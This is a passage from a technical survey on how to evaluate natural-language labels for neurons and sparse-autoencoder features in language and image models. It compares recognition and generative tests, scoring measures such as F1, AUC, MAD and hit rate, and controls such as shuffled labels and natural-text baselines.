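Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet" the same score as "dog" or "cat". Only IoU gives the correct label, "pet", a higher score than the other three.

Two sanity checks generalise this example. Both start from the correct concept for a neuron and leave the activations alone. The missing-labels test turns each 1 in the second list into a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test turns random 0s into 1s until there are twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably, by more than 0.001, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the checks on vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell:

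| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |

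Only five of the 18 measures passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is a minimum requirement, and a measure that passes may still be unreliable in other ways. The random changes seem to be a fair stand-in for real mistakes, since replacing a concept with a broader one, such as "dog" with "animal", gave almost the same results.

When a recognition score barely changes after the label is made worse, the reason is usually that the feature rarely activates. Suppose a feature activates on one input in 1,000 and its label is perfect. Broadening the label to fit twice as many inputs adds one false positive for every true positive. Precision drops from 1 to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to about 0.71. But only one in 999 inactive inputs is a false positive, so balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.9995, which is too little to notice.

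F1 is sensitive to the broader label in this example because inactive inputs appear in their natural proportion. In a detection test with equal numbers of active and random inactive passages, F1 would usually be insensitive to it as well.

Correlation appears twice in the table because its results also depend on sampling. On the half-top, half-random sample that simulation uses, correlation no longer reliably detects a label that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is why Huang and colleagues found modest precision and recall for labels that had scored well in simulation.

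The bias toward broad labels is greatest when raters see only the strongest activations, which is a common design in studies with human raters. The raters report what share of these inputs fits the label, which is recall with A restricted to the strongest activations. Inputs that fit the label but leave the feature inactive never appear, so they can't lower the score, and "animal" would get a perfect score for the pet neuron.

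Tests that use inputs from a generative model have the opposite bias. They fail the missing-labels test because inputs written from a label cannot be used to find what the label leaves out.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons whose correct concept was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They scored every neuron with correct and incorrect concepts and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, F1 scored 0.81, recall scored 0.67, and correlation on the half-top, half-random sample scored 0.66.

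### High scores for untrained models

If the items are fair and the measure is sound, a high score shows that the label describes the feature, but not that the model learned anything interesting. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by labelling features of models with random weights.

They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

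- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

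They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had Llama 3.1 70b write the labels and judge them by fuzzing. They scored the judge by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that it ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also print the scores of two randomly chosen features from each of several layers of the largest model. The scores from the first five of these layers average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the random model with trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the control. Ten features per version are too few to measure the gap, but they show that a random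 model can score high.

Labels for a random network's features can score highly because the network still turns the same word into similar internal states each time, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to single words. For example, one feature of a random model activates on the word "record", and a label describing it that way scored 0.969. The high score is justified because the label is correct, but the feature shows no sign of learning.

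Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had high-scoring labels. In the random models, most features stayed specific to one or a few tokens, and those that responded to more had lower scores. Autoencoders may therefore still find something of value in trained models, but a high average score cannot show that they do.

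The label for one of the random model's features describes the token "ol", but the five passages printed for that feature all contain words ending in "unted", such as "undaunted" and "vaunted". The label still scored 0.926. Perhaps the feature also activates on "ol" in passages that the paper does not print. Or, since the judge usually sees several passages at once in this kind of test, it may have noticed the same letters marked repeatedly and accepted those passages without using the label. The control items would not have this repetition. Scoring the feature with an unrelated label would show whether the score depends on the label.

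### Controls to run

In a shuffled-label control, the tester gives each feature's items to the judge again with another feature's label. If the score hardly falls, it did not depend on the label. This control takes as much work as the original test and catches cues that nobody has thought of, including repetition across passages. However, a label can pass even if it is far too broad, because a broad label about belts will still score higher on a belt feature's items than a label about web addresses. A tester who wants to know whether the details of a label matter should also score a broader and a narrower version of it, similar to the two sanity checks.

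**The best explanation-free rule.** The tester scores simple rules on the same items and reports the best result beside the judge's. For fuzzing, the rules should cover the position and the number of the marks. For simulation, they should cover position in the passage and the order of the passages. The tester should fix the list of rules in advance, since a rule picked after seeing the answers will look better than it is. Chen also gives a ceiling for every rule that reads only the marks:

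balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of mark patterns on active and inactive items. It is 0 if the patterns are equally common in both groups and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. At 0, no rule that predicts from these patterns whether an item is active can beat guessing on average.

**Matched active and inactive items.** Removing a cue is better than measuring it. To remove the position cue, the tester cuts all passages at random offsets. Joining several centred passages into a longer one does not work. When Chen tried it, the peaks moved to the centre of each piece. To remove the cue from marks, the tester can mark each inactive passage with the pattern from a randomly chosen active passage of the same feature and length. Chen derived this method but did not build a test with it.

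Cutting new passages also requires recomputing the activations correctly. GPT-2's internal state takes extreme values at the first position of any text, and the autoencoder Chen used needs a special beginning-of-text token there. Without that token, most of the activation fell on the first real word. Including it raised the median correlation between the recomputed values and Neuronpedia's from 0.082 to 0.978.

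**Inputs beyond the top activations.** Measuring correlation over a whole dataset avoids the bias toward broad labels, but it is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Top Activations* that having people check one label against 50,000 images would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheap, but if only 50 of the 50,000 images fit the label, a sample of 180 has about a five-in-six chance of containing none of them.

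Their solution is importance sampling. An image model that takes little compute estimates which images fit the label, and the sampler more often draws images where this estimate and the neuron's activation together contribute most to the correlation. Each image is weighted in inverse proportion to how often the sampler draws it, so one drawn at 20 times the normal rate counts for a twentieth. This weighting keeps the sample from exaggerating the match between the label and the neuron, whereas the half-top, half-random design has no such correction. The method needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

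Human error also makes rare concepts harder to test. The raters were wrong about 23% of the time, so among random images their false alarms would far outnumber the real cases. *Beyond Top Activations* combines several ratings of each image with the image model's prediction to estimate the probability that the image fits the label. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of testing 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160.

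The best labelling method, Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations, averaged a correlation of only about 0.2 across two image classifiers. It was the only method in the comparison designed to fit the whole range of activations. Newer methods that use a language model to describe the strongest activations did no better than simpler ones, partly because the newer methods' labels were too specific.

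A tester without a model that takes little compute to run can guide the sampling with the activations alone. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found this less efficient than sampling guided by such a model, but still much better than random sampling, in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the same work. The same correction applies to text, where the tester has already recorded the activations.

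## How to run a generative test on a feature label

One feature of Llama 3.1 8b had the label "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model this label in *SAEExplainer*, and it wrote a sentence beginning "The analyst checks the figures twice before she signs the report". The sentence fits the label well, but the feature's activation was zero throughout. Another label for the feature was film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text written from that label activated the feature strongly.

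The same check works for any label:

1. Give the writer the label and nothing else. A writer that also sees active passages can imitate them, and then even a bad label will score well.
2. Ask for varied texts, and remove duplicates.
3. Run each text through the model under study, record the feature's activation on every token, and keep the highest value.
4. Do the same for control texts, which the writer did not produce from the label.
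5. Calculate how many of the written texts activate the feature, and how their activations compare with those of the controls.

### Early versions for text

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, used a generative test to choose between candidate labels. Their method, SASC (Summarize and Score), works on anything that turns text into a number. They applied it to parts of the language model BERT, and to models that predict activity in a small region of a person's brain from the story the person is hearing. GPT-3 reads 30 three-word phrases that produce high values and proposes five labels. For each label it then writes ten sentences that fit and ten unrelated ones. The score is

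score = (mean activation on related sentences − mean activation on unrelated sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the activation over a corpus. SASC keeps the label with the highest score.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the scoring step helps by building 54 artificial modules that each respond to a known subject, such as sports. SASC found the right label 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a method that only summarises the phrases. When they added noise to the activations behind the summaries, SASC's accuracy fell to 68% and the other method's to 46%.

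In generation scoring, EleutherAI's 2024 version of the test, a language model writes ten texts from a feature's label, and the score is the number that activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels for GPT-2 features, and for a significant fraction of them the writing model did not produce activating text. EleutherAI could not tell whether that model was too weak or the labels left out context that the features need.

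### CoSy, a version for images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests the labels of neurons in image models. A text-to-image model first generates 50 images from the label, usually with the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of [label]". The model under study then processes these images and a control set of natural photographs, normally from the validation split of the dataset it was trained on. Many neurons have a separate value for each region of the image, so *CoSy* averages these values to get one activation per image.

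The last step compares the two groups of activations using two scores. One is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here the share of all pairs of one drawn image and one control image in which the drawn image has the higher activation. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (mean activation on drawn images − mean activation on controls) / standard deviation on controls

MAD is nearly the same as the SASC score. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so one extreme value hardly affects it. MAD also reflects how much stronger the activations are.

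Kopf and colleagues checked the method on neurons in classifiers' output layers, whose correct labels are known because each neuron stands for one class, such as "coffee mug". Across four classifiers, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the right label and between 0.44 and 0.49 with a random one. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 with the right label and close to zero with a random one. The low scores for random labels also rule out the possibility that the neurons were just reacting to the artificial look of the generated images, since random labels would then have scored well too.

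### Hit rate, coverage and thresholds

For text, the simplest score is the hit rate. A hit is a written text whose activation is above some threshold τ:

hit rate = number of written texts with activation above τ / number of written texts

Pepper and colleagues write ten texts per label and set the activation threshold τ to zero, because typical activation sizes differ widely between features. Even a stray activation then counts as a hit, so they discard the activation on the token that marks the beginning of the text. One of the autoencoders they used was not trained on that token and produced many spurious activations on it.

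Coverage, the share of features with at least one hit, is a much more lenient measure than the mean hit rate. For one set of existing labels, the mean hit rate was 50.8% and coverage was 87.2%. Each feature had six rounds of ten texts in which to get a hit. If those 60 texts were independent, even a label with a true hit rate of 5% would get at least one hit 95% of the time. High coverage therefore shows that few labels are completely wrong, but not that most are accurate.

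Other testers set a higher threshold. *SAGE* (2025), which describes an automated agent for labelling features, counts a hit only if the activation exceeds half the feature's highest recorded activation. He, Zhao and colleagues found that Neuronpedia's labels for one layer of Gemma 2 9b scored 21% on this measure. The same labels scored 63% on a measure that compares text written to fit the label with text written without the concept. Many of the labels must therefore have led to text that activated the feature more than the control text did, but not strongly.

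### When the scores disagree

Three invented cases show how the choice of score can change the verdict. In each, a writer has produced ten texts from a label.

- **A neuron that is slightly active on everything.** Its maximum is 4. Half of the written texts reach 0.2 and half reach 0.4, and so do the controls.
- **A rare feature with weak hits.** Its maximum is 80. All ten written texts reach 8. One control in 1,000 reaches 40 and the rest are at zero.
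- **A rare feature with strong hits and some misses.** The maximum and the controls are the same as for the previous feature. Seven written texts reach 60 and three are at zero.

| Case | Hit rate, any nonzero activation | Hit rate, above half the maximum | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active on everything | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rare feature, weak hits | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 6.3 |
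| Rare feature, strong hits and misses | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 33.2 |

If any nonzero activation counts as a success, the neuron's label gets a perfect score even though it is unrelated to what the neuron does. The comparison with controls reveals the problem. AUC and MAD rank the two rare features differently. The label that always produces some activation scores higher on AUC, while the one that usually produces a strong activation scores higher on MAD.

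MAD is also unreliable for rare features, because it divides by the standard deviation of the controls. If one text in 1,000 activates the feature, a random sample of 500 controls has a 61% chance of containing no text that activates it. The standard deviation is then zero and MAD is undefined.

Puri and colleagues rescale AUC so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5. The result is a Gini coefficient:

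G = 2 × AUC − 1

A short calculation shows how G relates to the hit rate. Let h be the share of written texts that activate the feature at all, and c the share of controls that do. Suppose that active texts in both groups have the same range of strengths, and that a tie counts as half a win. The written text wins outright if only it is active, and wins half the time on average if both texts are active or neither is. Then

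AUC = h(1 − c) + ½[hc + (1 − h)(1 − c)] = ½(1 + h − c)

and so G = h − c. For a rare feature, c is almost zero, and G is nearly the same as the hit rate with a threshold of zero. For a neuron that is active on everything, h and c are both 1 and G is 0. A tester who reports hit rates should therefore always give the hit rate of the controls as well.

Ignoring the sign or mishandling ties can make the Gini score misleading. Puri and colleagues take the score's absolute value because some neurons represent a concept by a low activation. But a label meant to describe what activates a feature should not get credit when its texts lower the activation, so the tester also needs to check the sign. Ties are very common because autoencoder features are at zero on most text, and the formula that Puri and colleagues print gives no credit for them. Taken literally, it would give an AUC of 0, and so an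 absolute Gini of 1, to a label whose texts never activate the feature. Counting each tie as half a win avoids this.

### How many texts to write

A hit rate from ten texts is a rough estimate. If each text independently has a probability h of activating the feature, the standard error of the measured hit rate from n texts is

√[h(1 − h) / n]

With a true hit rate of h = 0.7 and n = 10 texts, the standard error is √0.021, or about 14 percentage points. A label with that hit rate would score 50% or less about one time in seven, and 90% or more about as often. With 100 texts, the standard error falls to 4.6 points. Ten texts per feature are enough for an average over thousands of features, but not for choosing between two labels for the same feature. Pepper and colleagues' standard errors for such averages were below one point. If two labels have true hit rates of 70% and 50%, the standard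 error of the difference with ten texts each is 21 points, about as large as the difference.

Small samples are especially misleading when a tester scores several labels and keeps the best. If six labels each have a true hit rate of 70% and each is scored on ten texts, the highest of the six scores will average about 87%. Pepper and colleagues avoid this by choosing the best of six candidates on one set of texts, then writing new texts for the winner and reporting only its score on those.

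Singh and colleagues' comparison of SASC's labels with human labels does not guard against lucky scores. For parts of BERT, SASC's labels averaged 1.6 standard deviations on the test and human labels averaged 1.0. But SASC chose its labels for their high scores on this same test, and people did not choose theirs that way, so luck may explain some of the gap.

### Choosing the controls

Controls can come from natural text, as in Puri and colleagues' test, or from a language model told to avoid the concept. EleutherAI says language models are not consistently good at writing negations, or text that almost contains a concept. SASC uses sentences that GPT-3 wrote to be unrelated to the concept, but Singh and colleagues warn that badly written ones could bias the score, and suggest samples from a general corpus as an alternative.

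Control sentences written to avoid the label's concept could bias the test in either direction. If the label is "belt", the writer might write about trousers and braces instead. If the feature responds a little to clothing in general, these controls will activate it and the label will look worse than it is. Or the writer might choose bland sentences that activate hardly any features, and the label will look better than it is. A random sample of natural text avoids both problems and takes little work to collect. Puri and colleagues used their whole evaluation dataset of 5.4 million sentences.

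Some natural controls will contain the concept by chance, but this matters little if the concept is rare. When Kopf and colleagues removed photographs of the correct class from the controls and repeated their check, the average AUC for correct labels was again 0.98 or 0.99.

One weakness of natural controls is that they differ from the model-written texts in authorship as well as subject. A feature that responds to a language model's polished style would activate on every model-written text, whatever the label. Texts written from other features' labels can serve as a second control group, as random labels do in Kopf and colleagues' work. A tester checking many labels already has these texts and only needs to measure the feature on them.

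### Faults of the writer

A low score can result from a bad label or a bad writer, and a writer can also make a bad label score well.

A common shortcut is to copy words from the label. In another of He, Zhao and colleagues' examples, the label mentions the programming language Dart, a file called "package:flutter/foundation.dart", the library "dart:core", and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". The text written from it has the file, the library and all three terms in a single sentence. The feature activates strongly on this text, which shows that it responds to something on the list, but doesn't show which item or whether it would respond to ordinary Dart code.

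Copying the label's words into the test texts is harmless if the label is about particular words, as in "the word 'each'". For a label about a subject or a meaning, the tester can ask for half the texts to avoid the label's main words, and report the two halves separately. The tester can also adapt a check that EleutherAI used to find features that ignore context, which placed one activating token among 19 random ones and measured whether the feature still activated. Here, the tester would place words from the label among random tokens. If these random texts activate the feature as often as the written ones, the hits are evidence only that the feature responds to those words.

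Writers also tend to write about a concept when they should give an instance of it. A feature labelled "irony" should activate on ironic remarks, but a writer might produce a paragraph on the history of irony. In their prompt, Puri and colleagues tell the writer that it need not state the concept. Their examples suggest German phrases for the concept "German language" and Java code for "start of a Java function".

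**Stereotyped text.** A writer often produces ten versions of the same sentence, which together carry little more information than one. If the results for any two texts have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is √[1 + (n − 1)ρ] times the value given by the formula above. With ten texts and a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 14 points to 28.

Puri and colleagues ask the generating model to vary style, tone, context, length and structure, send the request 15 times, and remove duplicates. Measuring how similar the results are also helps. Kopf and colleagues did this for images by calculating the average similarity of pictures generated from the same prompt, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. With their usual prompt, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.89 and Stable Cascade scored 0.94, so they could expect more variety from Stable Diffusion XL. Adding a second generating model from a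 different developer helps too, because its tendencies will be at least partly different.

A label can score low because the model generating the test text or images can't produce what the label describes. Kopf and colleagues found that labels from MILAN, an automatic labelling method for image models, had an average AUC below 0.65 in every model they tested. MILAN's labels include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues argue that such labels are partly at fault, since a label should be easy for people to understand. But "white areas" is easy to understand and could be exactly right for a neuron in an early layer, so a low score on this test doesn't show that the label is wrong.

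Some text features are also hard to test generatively. EleutherAI found a few features that activate at a fixed position in a passage, whatever the words. If that position is several hundred tokens in, a writer who produces short texts will never reach it. EleutherAI also describes a feature that activates on unrelated function words and punctuation but makes the model more likely to output "her" or "she". A label that states this effect does not tell a writer what text would activate the feature.

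As a control, a second language model or a person reads each text before anything is measured and rejects those that don't fit the label. If most texts fail this check, the test has no result. If the texts fit but the feature stays inactive, as with the verbs ending in "-s", the label is wrong. Format errors are easier to catch. Pepper and colleagues study models trained for chat, so they ask for short conversations between a user and an assistant and convert them to the model's own chat format. Only 0.04% of the outputs did not follow the requested layout.

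Text written for the test can activate a feature more strongly than any recorded example. The sentence about Dart reached an activation of 135.5, while the highest value stored on Neuronpedia for that feature was 80.6. For the feature that responds to "Hates", the figures were 12.4 and 3.0. He, Zhao and colleagues take these higher activations as a sign that their labels are good. But the "Hates" text strings together three invented film titles that all contain the word, and few real passages do that. A feature may respond to such text and stay inactive on the ordinary cases that the label is supposed to cover.

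Kopf and colleagues compared generated and natural images of the same 50 classes and found that the generated ones activated the correct output neuron slightly more, though the two ranges overlapped heavily. The prompt affected how realistic the images were. Images from "a painting of" were the least similar to real photographs, and the close-up prompt worked well for objects but less well for scenes. The equivalent check for text is to search a corpus for natural passages that fit the label and calculate their hit rate. If the written texts score 90% and the natural ones 40%, the writer has found an unusually effective kind of text, and the 40% rate is the better guide to how the feature behaves in use.

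### What a high score leaves open

A label can have a perfect hit rate even though the feature also activates on unrelated inputs. The hypothetical feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles would activate on every text written from the label "mentions of Socrates" and on almost no control texts. Writing 1,000 more texts from that label would not reveal the response to Los Angeles, because none of them would mention the city.

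Puri and colleagues found a real feature like this. Its label described its main concept correctly, but many of its strongest activations in natural text came from passages about something else. They note that a high score on their generative test does not guarantee that a feature has a single meaning or affects the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on AUC or MAD alone, because neither passed both of their sanity checks. Recorded passages that activate a feature, or new variations on them, can show what else it responds to.

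## Labels that pass one test and fail the other

Pepper and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same features and kept the best label under each. For one autoencoder feature in Llama 3.3 70B, the best label under the detection test was "Technical code documentation and explanatory text". It had an F1 of 0.86, but none of the texts that a language model wrote from it activated the feature. The best label under the generative test was "A CMake variable that holds the path to a library or executable" (CMake is a tool for building software). Every text written from that label activated the feature, but its detection F1 was 0, meaning a judge using it correctly accepted no active passages.

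### Six candidate labels for each feature

Most label writers read passages that activate a feature. Pepper and colleagues instead had the model describe its own features. An autoencoder feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. This direction is a list of numbers as long as the one that represents a token, so the researchers could put it in place of a word in the question "What is the meaning of …?" and let the model complete the answer.

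Without further help, the answers are fluent but often wrong. For a feature that activates on code for handling events, one answer was "a small hill or mound of earth". Pepper and colleagues therefore trained an adapter, a small function that changes the direction before it enters the question. The language model itself stays the same. The simplest adapter is

f(h) = αh + b

where h is the feature's direction, α is a single number and b is a fixed list of numbers, 4,096 of them for Llama 3.1 8B. Training adjusts α and b until the model tends to reproduce the existing labels of a set of training features. A larger adapter adds a term with about half a million more numbers, which lets it treat some directions differently from others.

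To label a new feature, they multiply its direction by each of six scales and pass each result to the adapter, which produces one candidate label per scale. As in the generative test described earlier, they then pick the best label and report only its score from a second round with a new random seed.

Pepper and colleagues put the existing labels through the same selection. Each feature has only one existing label, so they entered it either as six identical copies or together with five paraphrases written by a language model.

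They selected labels once for detection F1 and once for hit rate. The two scores reported for a method therefore often describe different labels, and a method can score well on both even if none of its labels does.

### A tie on one test and a lead on the other

The main results concern Llama Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B whose labels are on Neuronpedia. Some of the adapters were trained on those labels, and others on labels by Goodfire, an interpretability company with its own autoencoders, or on descriptions of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. For the Wikipedia topics, the directions came from the model's internal state on prompts such as "Tell me about factorials".

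| Source of the six candidates | Detection F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing label, six copies | 0.722 | 36.6% |
| Existing label and five paraphrases | 0.712 | 41.1% |
| Larger adapter, Llama Scope labels | 0.722 | 44.6% |
| Simple adapter, Llama Scope labels | 0.706 | 46.1% |
| Larger adapter, Goodfire labels | 0.677 | 43.6% |
| Simple adapter, Goodfire labels | 0.677 | 47.6% |
| Simple adapter, Wikipedia topics | 0.519 | 39.3% |
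| No trained adapter | 0.577 | 30.1% |

The best adapter on detection ties with the existing labels at an F1 of 0.722, so F1 alone would show no gain from the adapters. On hit rate, all four adapters trained on feature labels beat both versions of the existing labels. The simple adapter trained on Goodfire labels has the highest hit rate, but its F1 is lower than that of the labels already on Neuronpedia.

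The results of the two tests differ most for the Wikipedia adapter. It was not trained on any autoencoder features, yet texts written from its labels activated the features 39.3% of the time, slightly more often than texts written from the existing labels (36.6%). On the recognition test, its labels had an F1 of only 0.519, compared with 0.722 for the existing labels.

Part of the adapters' lead in hit rate comes from having six different candidates to choose from. Paraphrasing the existing labels raised their hit rate by 4.5 points to 41.1%, which is a fairer baseline for the adapters. The adapters also did not reach more features. The adapter with the highest hit rate covered 67.1% of features, and the paraphrased labels covered 67.8%. With either set of labels, about a third of the features stayed inactive on everything the model wrote, so the gain came from more reliable labels for the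 other two-thirds.

The F1 scores are also modest, since accepting every passage in a balanced test would give an F1 of 0.67. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the judge and also wrote the texts for the generative test.

The existing and adapter labels can differ far more on an individual feature than on average. The event-handling feature had the existing label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 50 other features shared. Only 2% of the texts written from it activated the feature. The adapter's labels, such as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", had hit rates of 98% to 100%. Pepper and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also counted similar cases. For 87 of 3,243 Llama Scope features, no text written from the existing label or its paraphrases activated the feature, while all ten texts written from at least one of the model's own labels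 did.

### Agreement in the larger model

In Llama 3.3 70B the two tests mostly agreed. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on Goodfire's labels for that model and used the 70B model as both judge and writer:

| Source of the six candidates | Detection F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple adapter | 0.760 | 66.8% |
| Larger adapter | 0.747 | 69.7% |
| Existing label and five paraphrases | 0.701 | 60.4% |
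| Existing label, six copies | 0.673 | 50.0% |
| No trained adapter | 0.538 | 48.1% |

Both adapters beat the existing labels on both tests, and the two rankings are the same except that the adapters swap places. Either test would have been enough to decide whether to replace the existing labels, but choosing between the adapters requires deciding which test matters more.

This agreement is between averages over many features, and each average uses labels chosen to do well on that test. The tests can still disagree strongly about which label suits a given feature. The CMake example comes from one of these adapters.

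### Pairs of labels for the same feature

To find the features on which the tests disagreed most, Pepper and colleagues took 1,000 features for each of the two 70B adapters and compared the label that won on detection with the label that won on generation. They ranked the features by

Δ = [F1(d) − F1(g)] + [HR(g) − HR(d)]

where d is the detection winner, g is the generation winner and HR is the hit rate. Δ reaches its maximum of 2 when each label scores 1 on its own test and 0 on the other. They published the five highest-ranked features for each adapter, including these three:

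| Label | Chosen for | Detection F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Technical code documentation and explanatory text" | detection | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| "A CMake variable that holds the path to a library or executable" | generation | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "The person's name is being requested or provided" | detection | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "The assistant is asking for the user's name" | generation | 0.31 | 1.00 |
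| "Rhetorical questions and statements of disbelief or astonishment" | detection | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A pun on "chicken" and "egg" (shortened) | generation | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the first two pairs, the broader label does better on detection. Nearly all the recorded active passages are technical documentation of some kind, and few of the inactive ones are, so the judge can tell them apart. But "technical documentation" covers many kinds of text, and the writer's examples were of kinds that don't activate the feature. The CMake label names something that does activate it, but is too narrow for detection. The judge finds no CMake paths in the recorded passages and rejects them all.

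Pepper and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that a typical feature has a core of inputs that activate it strongly and a periphery of related inputs that activate it less reliably. The judge misses fewer active passages when the label includes the periphery, but a label that names the core is more useful to the writer because it makes it easier to produce text that activates the feature.

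This picture fits the name feature well, since asking a user for a name is one way a name can be "requested or provided". It fits the third pair less well, because a pun about chickens and eggs is not a kind of rhetorical question or statement of disbelief. Those two labels may describe separate groups of inputs that happen to activate the same feature. In another of the ten published pairs, the label that won the generation test is the fragment "My existence or presence is", which doesn't describe a class of inputs. Its hit rate was 100%, perhaps because the writer repeated the words.

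These pairs are the most extreme of 1,000 features for each adapter, so they show how far the two tests can diverge but not how far they usually do. Luck also affects the scores. Each label's score on the test it was not chosen for comes from the first round of scoring, without a fresh seed. A label with a true hit rate of 10% has about a 35% chance of getting no hits from ten independent texts, so some labels that scored zero probably have low but nonzero hit rates. Scores on the test a label was chosen for do come from a fresh seed, but the ranking by Δ also uses those scores, so it favours features whose scores happened to come out high.

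Luck cannot explain the whole gap. If two labels both had a true hit rate of 50%, the chance that one would get ten hits out of ten and the other none would be about one in a million. Even if the ten texts were fairly similar, such a result would be rare among 1,000 features.

The two tests' winning labels were often produced at different scales, a further sign that the tests favour different kinds of label. Among the 20 features with the highest Δ for each adapter, the generation winner came from a larger scale than the detection winner in 17 cases. For the larger adapter, the median scale was 2.1 for detection winners and 4.45 for generation winners.

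The formula for the adapter suggests why. At a small scale, the fixed list b outweighs αh, so the model produces a description typical of the training labels. At a large scale, the feature's own direction dominates. Pepper and colleagues confirmed this by training an adapter on labels in capital letters. At a scale of 0.5, all of its labels were in capitals, and at 5.5 only 1.4% were. One feature's label changed from a generic remark about the assistant explaining a new concept, at 0.5, to "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING" at 1.3. This adapter's hit rate rose from 13% at 0.5 to 43% at 2.1, then fell to 25% at 5.5, where the event-handling feature's label had become a remark about prepositions.

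### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

Puri and colleagues score each label on both kinds of test, so their results show whether a label can pass one and fail the other. Their generative measure, clarity, is a Gini score that compares texts written for the label with a whole corpus. Their recognition measures, responsiveness and purity, both start from the same recorded passages.

For each feature they draw 500 passages from the corpus, 50 from those with the highest activations and 450 from the rest of the range. A language model reads the passages without seeing the activations and rates how clearly each one expresses the label, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). They discard the passages rated 1. Responsiveness is the Gini score for the remaining passages, comparing those that fit the label with those that don't. Purity is the average precision:

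purity = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j

To compute purity, they rank the passages by activation, highest first. At each position j, p_j is the share of passages so far that fit the label, and r_j is the share of all fitting passages that have appeared so far. This reverses the earlier use of "precision" and "recall", because it treats the feature as a detector of the label, not the label as a predictor of the feature. In terms of the two sets, p_j estimates |A ∩ C| / |A|, with A limited to activations above the one at position j. Purity is low when unrelated passages are among the strongest activations.

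One autoencoder feature of Gemma 2 2B has a label about the frequent presence of the token "self" in object-oriented programming, where it refers to the current object. Its responsiveness was 0.93, equivalent to an AUC of 0.965, so passages that fit the label nearly always had higher activations than passages that didn't. Its purity was 0.81, so most of the strongest activations were on fitting passages, with some on other tokens. The feature activates on only some uses of "self", and the label doesn't specify which. Its clarity was therefore low, because texts written from the label often used the word in ways that didn't activate the feature.

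Responsiveness can also be high when purity is close to zero. Suppose 15 of the 500 passages fit a label and rank 36th to 50th by activation, below 35 unrelated passages and above the other 450. Each fitting passage ranks above 450 of the 485 unrelated ones, so the AUC is 0.93 and responsiveness is 0.86. Purity is only 0.18, because unrelated passages outnumber fitting ones at every rank down to the last fitting passage.

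A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B resembles this invented case. Its label, from the research lab Transluce, was about names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna". The label scored well on clarity and responsiveness but near zero on purity, because the neuron also activates on certain uses of the word "is" and some patterns in code. Puri and colleagues wrote another label, about the presence of the word "is", which scored lower on clarity and responsiveness but much higher on purity.

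They consider their own label more accurate. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because purity depends on how common a concept is. If a neuron's activations had nothing to do with a label, purity would roughly equal the share of passages that fit the label. That share is tiny for names like "Bryony" but could be large for "is". Each label describes part of what activates the neuron, and a complete label would have to mention both parts.

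Whole groups of features show the same split. Puri and colleagues used one procedure to label 1,000 neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 2B and 1,000 features from each of two autoencoders for that layer:

| What the labels describe | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Features of an autoencoder with about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Features of an autoencoder with about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

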